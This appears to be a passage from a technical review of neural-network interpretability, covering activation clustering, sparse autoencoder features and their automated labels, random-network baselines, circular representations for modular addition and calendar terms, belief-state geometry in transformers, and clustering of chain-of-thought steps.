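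The method works on larger networks if the investigator limits the number of layers. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, four layers with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters allow 800,000 paths, and the images followed 28,712 of them. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47 per cent of the images. To name the clusters, Kroeger and Bindschaedler showed a language model groups of images whose paths differed in only one layer and asked it what distinguished the groups. The answers for an early layer included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones", which are easy to check by eye. Other answers were vague, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light". Nobody tested whether people could use the labels to sort new images.

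The most practical use of the clusters needs no names. If an image takes a path through them that was rare in training, it is probably unlike the training images, and a person should check the network's answer. On three networks, this method gave an unfamiliar image a higher strangeness score than a familiar one about 97 per cent of the time. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the best of the three rival methods reached 79 per cent. However, these paths came from a different kind of clustering, which reduced each activation vector to six summary statistics, such as its average and its maximum, so the results don't show that the k-means clusters in the other experiments would work as well. The experimenters also chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that supplied one of the seven test sets.

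## Sparse autoencoder features: labels that almost fit and labels for random networks

Most of the methods described so far put each activation vector into a single group. A sparse autoencoder lets one vector belong to many groups, which should help with the mixed clusters that k-means and Ward's method produce. Sparse autoencoders have become a popular tool for studying language models, and another language model usually writes short labels for their features. A label can fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly and still miss much of what else activates it. Features from untrained networks can also get labels that score about as well as those from trained networks, so an accurate label may reveal nothing about what the network learned.

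### Many groups for each vector

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each feature, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so the second line adds up the directions, each multiplied by its number in z. A feature is active when its number is above zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for autoencoders, give the standard training loss:

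loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term adds up the numbers in z, and λ sets the weight of this sum.

Suppose a layer of two units represents a picture of a red square as (3, 4), where the redness contributes (3, 0) and the squareness (0, 4). An autoencoder could rebuild this with a "red" feature at 3 and a "square" feature at 4, which sum to 7. A single "red square" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it equally well at 5. With λ = 0.2 the losses are 1.4 and 1.0, so training favours the combined feature if the autoencoder has room for it. Lowering the 5 to 4.9 reduces the loss slightly further, because it adds 0.01 to the reconstruction term and takes 0.02 off the penalty. This shrinkage is a known flaw of the penalty. A common variant, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps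 only the k largest numbers in z.

The penalty adds up the sizes of the active features, although counting them would seem more natural. Barez and colleagues explain that a small change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count can't guide training. They add that the features' directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the sizes tiny and the directions long.

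K-means is close to a special case of a sparse autoencoder in which exactly one feature is active, always with a value of 1, so the rebuilt vector is the centroid. With 80 active features, a token can count as a verb, as French and as part of a legal document at once. But sparse features aren't necessarily meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild every vector perfectly with only one active at a time, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

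### How a language model names a feature

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. In SAEBench, a program collects snippets of text that activate a feature, most of them strongly, and marks the tokens responsible. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes a description of the feature. A judge, also GPT-4o-mini, receives the description and 14 other snippets in random order. Ten are chosen at random, two are among those that activate the feature most strongly, and two come from a sample weighted towards strong activation. The score is the judge's accuracy at predicting which snippets activate the feature.

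This is much like Laina and colleagues' describability test, with a language model in place of the participants. The scores depend heavily on the mix of snippets. A judge that always answered "not active" would be right on about ten of the 14 snippets (71 per cent), but on only half of them in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive snippets. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. Random distractors also let an overly broad description score well, as with Laina and colleagues' images.

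### The letter near the start

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how closely features match a concept with exact boundaries, the first letter of a token. They paired each of 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B with each of the 26 letters, making 936 pairs. For each pair, they chose from the features active on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

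The feature covered roughly the same tokens as the letter in only 5 per cent of the pairs, and no feature matched a letter exactly. In another 55 per cent, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens (a median of 97 per cent) but contained a median of 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter. If a feature had both median values, only about 36 per cent of its tokens would begin with the letter. In most of the remaining pairs, the feature also covered another letter.

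The extra tokens for the "b" feature included "getBean" and "listBox". Across the alphabet, the features responded to 25 to 90 per cent of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, and to only 3 to 27 per cent of those with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical feature as roughly "the letter near the start". The tokens it missed were mostly not English, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". Choosing the feature with the best overall match, instead of the smallest one, gave a rough match in only 5 per cent of pairs.

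"The letter near the start" isn't an exact description either. The researchers tried four simple rules, such as "contains the letter", and one written by a language model. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of accepted tokens that are correct with the share of members found. A perfect rule scores 1. Over the whole vocabulary, every rule had a median F1 between 0.55 and 0.65. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

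Both scores can be right, because a description that is too broad can still score well on a balanced sample. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and a rule accepts 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. On a sample with equal numbers of each, the rule is right 95 per cent of the time. On the whole vocabulary, it accepts 950 correct tokens and 4,950 wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 0.28.

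By a strict standard, many of these features are unnamed, because no short description picks out their members. Someone who saw only the strongest examples might still confidently call one of them "starts with b". That label gives a fair idea of the feature, but anyone who used the feature to count words beginning with "b" would get nearly three times too many.

The sparsity term can also cause errors in the opposite direction. If a feature for the word "short" already includes part of the direction for "starts with s", the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by leaving the general "s" feature off for that word. Researchers call this absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that it affected 22 to 32 per cent of tokens in the widest Top-K autoencoders with 20 to 40 active features, but never more than 2.4 per cent in Top-K autoencoders with 160 or more. With 640, however, the main feature for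 one letter was active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. The same concept in the same network can therefore look incomplete, fairly clean or heavily mixed with others, depending on how many active features the researcher chose.

The match looks worse when we start from the features. A language model could write a rule for 79 per cent of randomly chosen features, but only 26 per cent of the sample had a rule that passed a test on held-out tokens. The share that people could never name is probably much smaller than the remaining 74 per cent, because the tokens came from a spelling exercise, where a feature that tracks a document's topic would be hard to recognise.

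Some features make more sense in pairs. The researchers took 120 pairs that were active together far more often than chance and looked at the tokens that activated both features. A rule described this overlap well for 37 pairs. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of sorting overlapped on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". In six pairs the overlap had no describable pattern, even when the two features were active together 18 times as often as chance. The researchers also asked a language model whether each overlap captured what the two features shared. The answer was yes for 38 per cent of the well-described overlaps and 37 per cent of the others, so the model's answers were not reliable without a test.

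### Labels for networks that learned nothing

A label can pass every test even when it describes something training did not produce. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on three random versions of each. The first version had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was similar to the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

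As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each occurrence of each token a new random vector, so "dog" had a different vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It was then given snippets with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions did relatively badly. An earlier study of one-layer networks had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

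The control suggests why random networks do so well. They passed as long as each token had a consistent input vector, even a random one. Random weights change that vector, but the word "papers" still produces similar activation vectors wherever it appears, so the autoencoder can give it a feature. Tony Plate raised a similar objection to Elman's tree.

Labels for such features can sound abstract. In one randomised network, a feature in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as representing individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A better model would presumably have written "the word Stark". That would have raised the random network's score, so better labelling alone won't solve the problem.

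Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. In the random ones it was generally lower, and features with more varied tokens tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Such features are much better evidence of a learned category than a high average score.

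The researchers recommend that anyone who reports label scores also run the same tests on a randomised network. A score is evidence of learning only to the extent that it is higher than the random network's. They also recommend that the field develop measures of how abstract a feature is. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks.

### Autoencoders with random parts

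In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The model, Gemma-2-2B, has vectors of 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoder had 73,728 features. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On a test where guessing would score 0.5, the labels for this version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

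They conclude that current tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, this baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that moves until its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8 can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The directions could therefore still learn a lot, and the weights that determine when a feature is active could change freely.

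A stricter version, which kept those activation weights fixed at random values, did much worse, and only about 30 per cent of its features had labels that scored above 0.7. The label test can therefore detect some failures to learn.

Matching features to named concepts was less informative. The researchers picked the best single feature for each concept, such as the language of a text. An autoencoder with completely random directions was right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a normal one, and one with random activation weights was right 65 per cent of the time. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will follow almost any concept by chance. This caution also applies to Rumbelow's test with named concepts.

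Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are the right ones. A normal autoencoder with 160 active features explained 85 per cent of the variation in Gemma's vectors. To test whether such a figure shows that an autoencoder has found the right features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four designs of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common directions.

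Top-K recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions when all were equally common, so the method can work. In a real language model, nobody can check how many it recovers, because the true directions are unknown.

What a reconstruction leaves out can greatly affect the model's output. Barez and colleagues report a test of a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which uses sparse features to rebuild the output of the modules that transform each token's vector separately. When researchers replaced the original outputs with the rebuilt ones throughout an 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

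### A different set of features from each run

When Nguyen and Kornblith retrained an image network, the clusters changed, but retraining had also changed the network itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model, the data and the order of the data the same, and varied only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

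They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, then paired the features of one with those of the other to make the average cosine between partners as high as possible. They did this once with the weights that activate each feature and once with its direction in the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and 30 per cent in larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B.

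The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a typical autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. The overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. The instability also depends partly on the design. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty were more stable than Top-K ones, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

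A feature that appears in only one run can still have a good label. On average, labels scored 0.72 on a test where guessing would score 0.5, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Labels for shared features tended to score higher, but the label for one unshared feature, for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A list of features from one run will therefore leave out some that people could easily name.

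The unshared features are not necessarily errors, since two autoencoders can divide the same information differently, as two maps can divide a country into different regions. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing the features as a useful way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Barez and colleagues add that broad groups of related features may be more consistent across runs than individual features.

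### Features with a role but no meaning of their own

Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check each for signs of danger. In 2024, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that this plan depends on assumptions that people often conflate. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but it is much less certain that they represent everything they compute this way. Even if they did, a person might not be able to understand each direction on its own.

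A counter in a computer program illustrates the last point. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The variable is discrete, and changing it changes the result, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who collected the inputs for which the counter had reached seven might find nothing in common among them, and would have to study how the program works to understand the counter.

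A network could likewise compute with discrete features, many of which have a role but no meaning visible in the text. An autoencoder might find such a feature correctly, and the labelling model would still fail to describe it. The low label score would then reflect the labelling method more than the feature. A cluster that people can't name could also have a role that the labelling method misses.

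The DeepMind researcher argued that research practice often assumes every feature has a simple meaning, anticipating the objection that nobody believes this. Ranking autoencoders by how many of their features people can interpret makes sense only if the real features are interpretable.

Another objection is that the counter is hypothetical. Known features that resemble counters, such as one for the nth item in a list, still respond to something visible in the text. The argument shows that uninterpretable features are possible, but not that they are common. There is also some evidence the other way. According to Zhang and colleagues, Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that units that seem to respond to several unrelated things often detect a single coherent pattern. If so, closer study could yield descriptions for some of the features that lack one.

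The share of features without a working label can't settle this, because a label may fail for several reasons. Finding one worrying feature in a list can be useful even if most of the others are obscure, but the list can support a promise that the model has no dangerous features only if the strong assumptions are true.

### Features of the activations, not of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worried that even if every feature had an accurate name, the features might describe patterns in the activations that the network never uses.

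Activation vectors preserve many patterns in the data. Suppose a network receives two measurements that always rise and fall together but processes them independently. The relationship will still appear in the hidden layer, and an autoencoder may learn several features for it. The features for words in random networks are an extreme case, because those networks haven't learned to do anything with the words.

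An autoencoder can also divide information differently from the network. The network's later layers may use colour and shape separately, but as in the red square example, the sparsity term favours one feature for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue circle". The vectors from the one layer the autoencoder is trained on can't show which division the later layers use.

Some readers replied that researchers can change a feature during a run and see whether the output changes as expected. That would expose features the network ignores, but it may not identify the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that tries to make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Their autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and the normal one scored 0.72. The test involves learning which of many features to swap, so it mostly checks whether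 the whole set is flexible enough, not whether the model uses any single feature as a unit.

Another reader argued that the features can be useful without matching the network's own units. Knowing that a vector represents a red square helps, the reader said, even if the network treats "red" and "square" separately, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" can be combined to find the effect of redness. The Apollo researchers answered that the same argument applies to the layer's raw units, which contain all the information before anyone trains an autoencoder. They saw the whole task as finding the combinations that later layers use.

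They agreed with critics that their examples don't prove the approach is doomed. They suggested methods that draw on several layers or on the network's weights, but accepted that the ordinary versions of some of these methods, including transcoders, have similar problems. The reader's reply seems good enough for someone who only wants to know what information a layer holds. It doesn't help someone who wants to predict what the network will do with that information, because two sets of features can describe the same vectors equally well but suggest different accounts of what the network does next.

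## Modular addition: structure with a formula but no categories

Some hidden layers can be described exactly without using categories. The best-known example is a small transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113, studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Counting modulo 113 returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network has a single layer, in which an attention module feeds 512 ReLU units. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number has its own input code, as each word did in Elman's network, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first, and took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right.

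### Adding by turning round a circle

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network's method to a clock, on which the hour after 12 is 1. If the numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, adding 9 to a number means rotating by the angle for 9, and a full turn doesn't change the result.

The network places each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 to 113. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

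cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here is 5 + 9 modulo 12, with k = 1, so that each step is 30 degrees.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 + 9 | 60° | (−0.87 × 0) − (0.50 × −1) = 0.50 | (0.50 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87 |

On this circle, 60 degrees is the position of 2, the right answer. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). In the example, the score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for its neighbours c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 for c = 8, on the far side of the circle.

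With 113 numbers and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be useful. The network instead uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart, but numbers that differ by 8 nearly coincide, because 8 × 14 is 112 and a full turn is 113. The other circles separate those numbers. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

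### Removing the key frequencies, and removing the rest

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer, and 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly over the 113 possible answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
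| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. So the network's performance depends on what the formula describes and hardly anything else. The rest seems slightly harmful, perhaps because it includes remnants of the memorised pairs. These results are much stronger evidence than a good label score for a feature, because they cover all of the network's behaviour on the task.

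Later work kept the circles and frequencies of the original account but revised one step, in which units multiply sines and cosines together. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks that add modulo 59 and found that the first layer of units mostly receives a plain sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Earlier researchers had thought that networks with different attention modules learned two different methods, a "Clock" that adds angles and a "Pizza" that adds the two points as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that both kinds of network form the same disc, which is what adding the points produces. The sum of two points on a circle lies along the line halfway between them, so its direction still depends on a + b, but it gets shorter as the points move apart. They conclude that the pure Clock doesn't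 arise in practice.

### What clustering does to a circle

Suppose someone who didn't know the formula ran k-means on points spread evenly round a circle. According to *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018), the best n centres are the centroids of n equal arcs, and on a circle of radius 1 the average squared distance from a point to its centroid is

1 − (n²/π²) sin²(π/n)

This is 0.59 for two groups, 0.32 for three, 0.19 for four and 0.12 for five. It falls smoothly, so no number of groups stands out as the right one. *Optimal Quantization on Spherical Surfaces* (2025) adds that the solution is unique only up to rotation, so the arcs can start anywhere. With 113 numbers on the circle, moving every border along by one number gives an equally good division, so there are at least 113 of them.

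People can even find names for some arcs. On the circle with k = 14, each number's nearest neighbours are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it. An arc of 23 numbers that starts at 0 contains all fifteen multiples of 8, followed by 7, 15, 23 and so on up to 63. An annotator might well label it "multiples of 8" and dismiss the other eight numbers as noise. If the arc starts seven places further round, the same label fits only eight of the 23.

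It is therefore a mistake to look for something the members of an arc have in common, as it was for the layer that arranged photographs by brightness. The network's computation doesn't change at an arc's border, and the formula already gives the exact position of every number.

The real groups in this network are groups of hidden units rather than inputs. Of the 512 units, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency, including 44 that respond to k = 14. Someone who clustered the units could label each group exactly by its frequency.

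The lack of groups among the inputs is surprising because the network's task is to sort pairs into 113 classes. Neural collapse, a well-known theory of classifiers, predicts that each class will shrink to a point and that all the points will be equally far apart, which would take 112 dimensions here. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition regularly arrange the points in a two-dimensional circle instead. A network can evidently learn to give separate answers without forming separate, unrelated categories.

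### Kolen's spinning wheel

The observer's choices matter even more in recurrent networks, where each hidden vector helps to produce the next. In the early 1990s, several researchers clustered these vectors, treated each cluster as a state, and recorded which state followed which. This gave them a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that such states may come from the observer instead of the network.

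His example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. Together, records from wheels of many speeds form a language in which the number of l's has to match the number of r's before them. A finite-state machine can't produce this language, because it would have to count without limit, but a context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can. Now suppose the observer watches the same wheels but divides the view into left, centre and right. The records then contain three matching runs, and describing them takes a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

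A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three regions, so the complicated languages come from the whole collection of wheels. The example still shows that a description in terms of states can depend on where someone drew the boundaries between regions.

Kolen's other argument applies to single networks. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow. Kolen started a network with three hidden units from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. After 50 steps, the points had spread across the whole region that the network reaches. Any clustering would have grouped the 1,000 points together at the start, although they had different futures. Points in smaller clusters would also spread apart, only later.

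This happens in networks that amplify small differences, and not all networks do. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks whose hidden units received random noise during training. Their vectors formed compact clusters, and from any point in a cluster, the same input symbol always led to the same next cluster, as in a finite-state machine. This consistency is a good general test of whether a division is real, because it depends on what the network does next and not on how the points look. How best to divide the space in other cases is still an open question, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020).

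The modular addition network isn't recurrent, but its arcs still depend on the observer. Kolen therefore seems to have overestimated how safe clustering is for networks without recurrence. Kolen's reason was that each layer in these networks keeps neighbouring points together.

### A pattern calculated in advance

If we count two situations as different only when they lead to different futures, we can sometimes calculate which differences a good predictor has to track. Suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 can't tell whether it was the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit,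 and the observer now knows where the source is in its cycle.

These probabilities are the observer's belief state. With three possible positions in the cycle, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If T is the table that gives the chance of each move between hidden states along with the symbol just seen, the new belief state is

new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T)

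In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this rule to predict what a trained transformer's activation vectors would look like. They chose a source with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They then trained a small transformer to predict the source's next symbol and recorded its final 64-number vectors. When they used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the predicted positions, the fractal appeared in that plane.

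A regression can produce a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked nearly as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training, so it wasn't present from the start.

For this source, the belief states closely track the probabilities of the next symbol, which the network has to represent anyway to give its answer. The two are easier to tell apart with a second source, which emits two random binary digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's vectors matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is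 a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). This pattern was spread over several layers and missing from the last one, where distinctions that don't affect the next symbol are no longer needed. Elman's network grouped words by what came next, but a network may also have to separate contexts that differ only in what comes after the next symbol.

Names would be of little use here. The corners of the triangle have names in the theory, but most vectors lie somewhere between them.

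### Circles that turn out to be seven points

Language models also contain circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked 1,000 groups by how hard each was to separate into simpler features, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th, so several higher-ranked groups have no such obvious description. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether some of those groups have an interpretation they missed.

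They also asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. When they moved a day's point to another position on the circle, Mistral's answer changed accordingly, and in the early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right, so having the circles doesn't show that Mistral adds by turning round them, as the small network does.

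In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses a different method. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation vector from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the month question's intermediate sum more than 60 per cent of the time (counting answers exactly 100 too high). The addition uses circles for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. At the layer where the two inputs combine, the researchers couldn't find the circle of months for the answer. The two studies are compatible if the model reads the starting month from the circle of months and does the sum elsewhere. In that case, moving the point on the circle changes the input to the sum, so it can't show how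 the model adds.

The circle of days may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days sit at seven corners with nothing between them, but also found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether a model uses the positions between days. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the vector round the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly halfway between days. Mentioning a time of day moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

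Gupta and colleagues also took 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. At first the vectors for different days overlapped, because the preceding words shifted all seven together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

In this case the clusters did match the named days, and the smooth curve was an artefact. K-means with seven groups would probably recover the days once the effect of context was removed. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive than others, and that days are an easy case because there are only seven. Researchers could still use their tests to distinguish a row of real clusters from a continuous line in other layers, by moving a vector gradually to see whether the output changes in steps, then checking whether natural inputs ever land in the gaps.

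Character counts look more like a real curve. When a text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict when to start a new line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) averaged the vectors of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for each number of characters in the line so far, from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of its variation. Replacing one position on this curve with another changed where the model broke the line. Ten sparse features covered the curve in overlapping stretches, one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next at 45 to 65. An accurate label for each feature would be a range of numbers, but "characters so far in this line" describes all ten. In T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, automatic labels often failed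 to mention the features' role in counting.

### The missing theory

In each of these successes, the researchers knew or guessed what quantity to look for. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the wrong quantities and made little progress until they had studied the sparse features. They say their geometric approach suits known continuous variables but becomes difficult for more complex concepts.

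Sometimes researchers can predict a model's internal structure from a theory of the text instead of a theory of the task. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics must place the months on a circle, and large language models show the predicted shape. The shape remains even when the researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere. These theories predict the shape but not how a model uses it, and the circle of months in Llama shows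 how different the shape and its use can be. The theories also apply only to families of words with a regular structure, which most vocabulary lacks.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that the source behind the fractal was purely artificial, so a network's ability to track belief states there doesn't mean language models do so for ordinary text. As a compromise, it proposes having one language model write ordinary-looking text while researchers secretly switch it among eight settings according to a rule they control, so that they know the right belief state at every word.

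In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without knowing what they would be about, and found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. A group can fill such a shape without encoding a mixture of possibilities if each feature just covers its own part. Levinson therefore checked whether a vector's position in the shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three random groups did.

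The most promising group seems to distinguish first, second and third person. But it passed only near the corners, where a single possibility dominates, and a language model couldn't reliably recognise the text at the second-person corner. Steering the model towards a chosen corner succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the best random group. The evidence that the group encodes a belief is still only suggestive, because nobody can yet calculate the correct position of every point in advance for grammatical person in Gemma, as was done for the fractal.

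## Later steps of reasoning in language models

The Analogator's hidden layer formed clusters with obvious names at step 1 and clusters that Blank couldn't describe at step 2. Current language models also work through problems in steps, but there is little evidence that they show the same pattern. When a model writes its reasoning as text, people can name groups of late steps as well as early ones, largely because they can read what the model wrote. When the steps stay in activation vectors, researchers can read some and not others, but the unreadable ones mostly fall between readable ones instead of coming at the end. No study seems to have compared how well people can describe early and late steps that stay in activation vectors.

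### Groups of written steps

Language models often solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) split three small models' answers into steps at markers such as "Step 1" and used k-means to sort the steps into five groups. For a Llama model's answers to SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, they read the steps in each group, then labeled and described the group.

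| Label | What the steps do, according to the description | Average position, real answers | Average position, simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Analysis | Lay out the setting before weighing the choices | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Problem Framing | Pick out the key facts, the question and the options | 1.99 | 1.58 |
| Answer Synthesis | Compare each option with the context | 2.98 | 2.14 |
| Scenario Description | Summarise the characters, actions and setting | 3.59 | 3.09 |
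| Detailed Option Evaluation | Combine the steps into a conclusion | 3.88 | 6.47 |

The simulated answers are ten-step sequences generated from how often one group followed another in the real answers. The study's caption labels the two columns the other way round, but that can't be right. Positions in a ten-step sequence average 5.5, or 4.5 if the count starts at zero, so at least one group in the simulated column must average at least that much, and none in the first column does.

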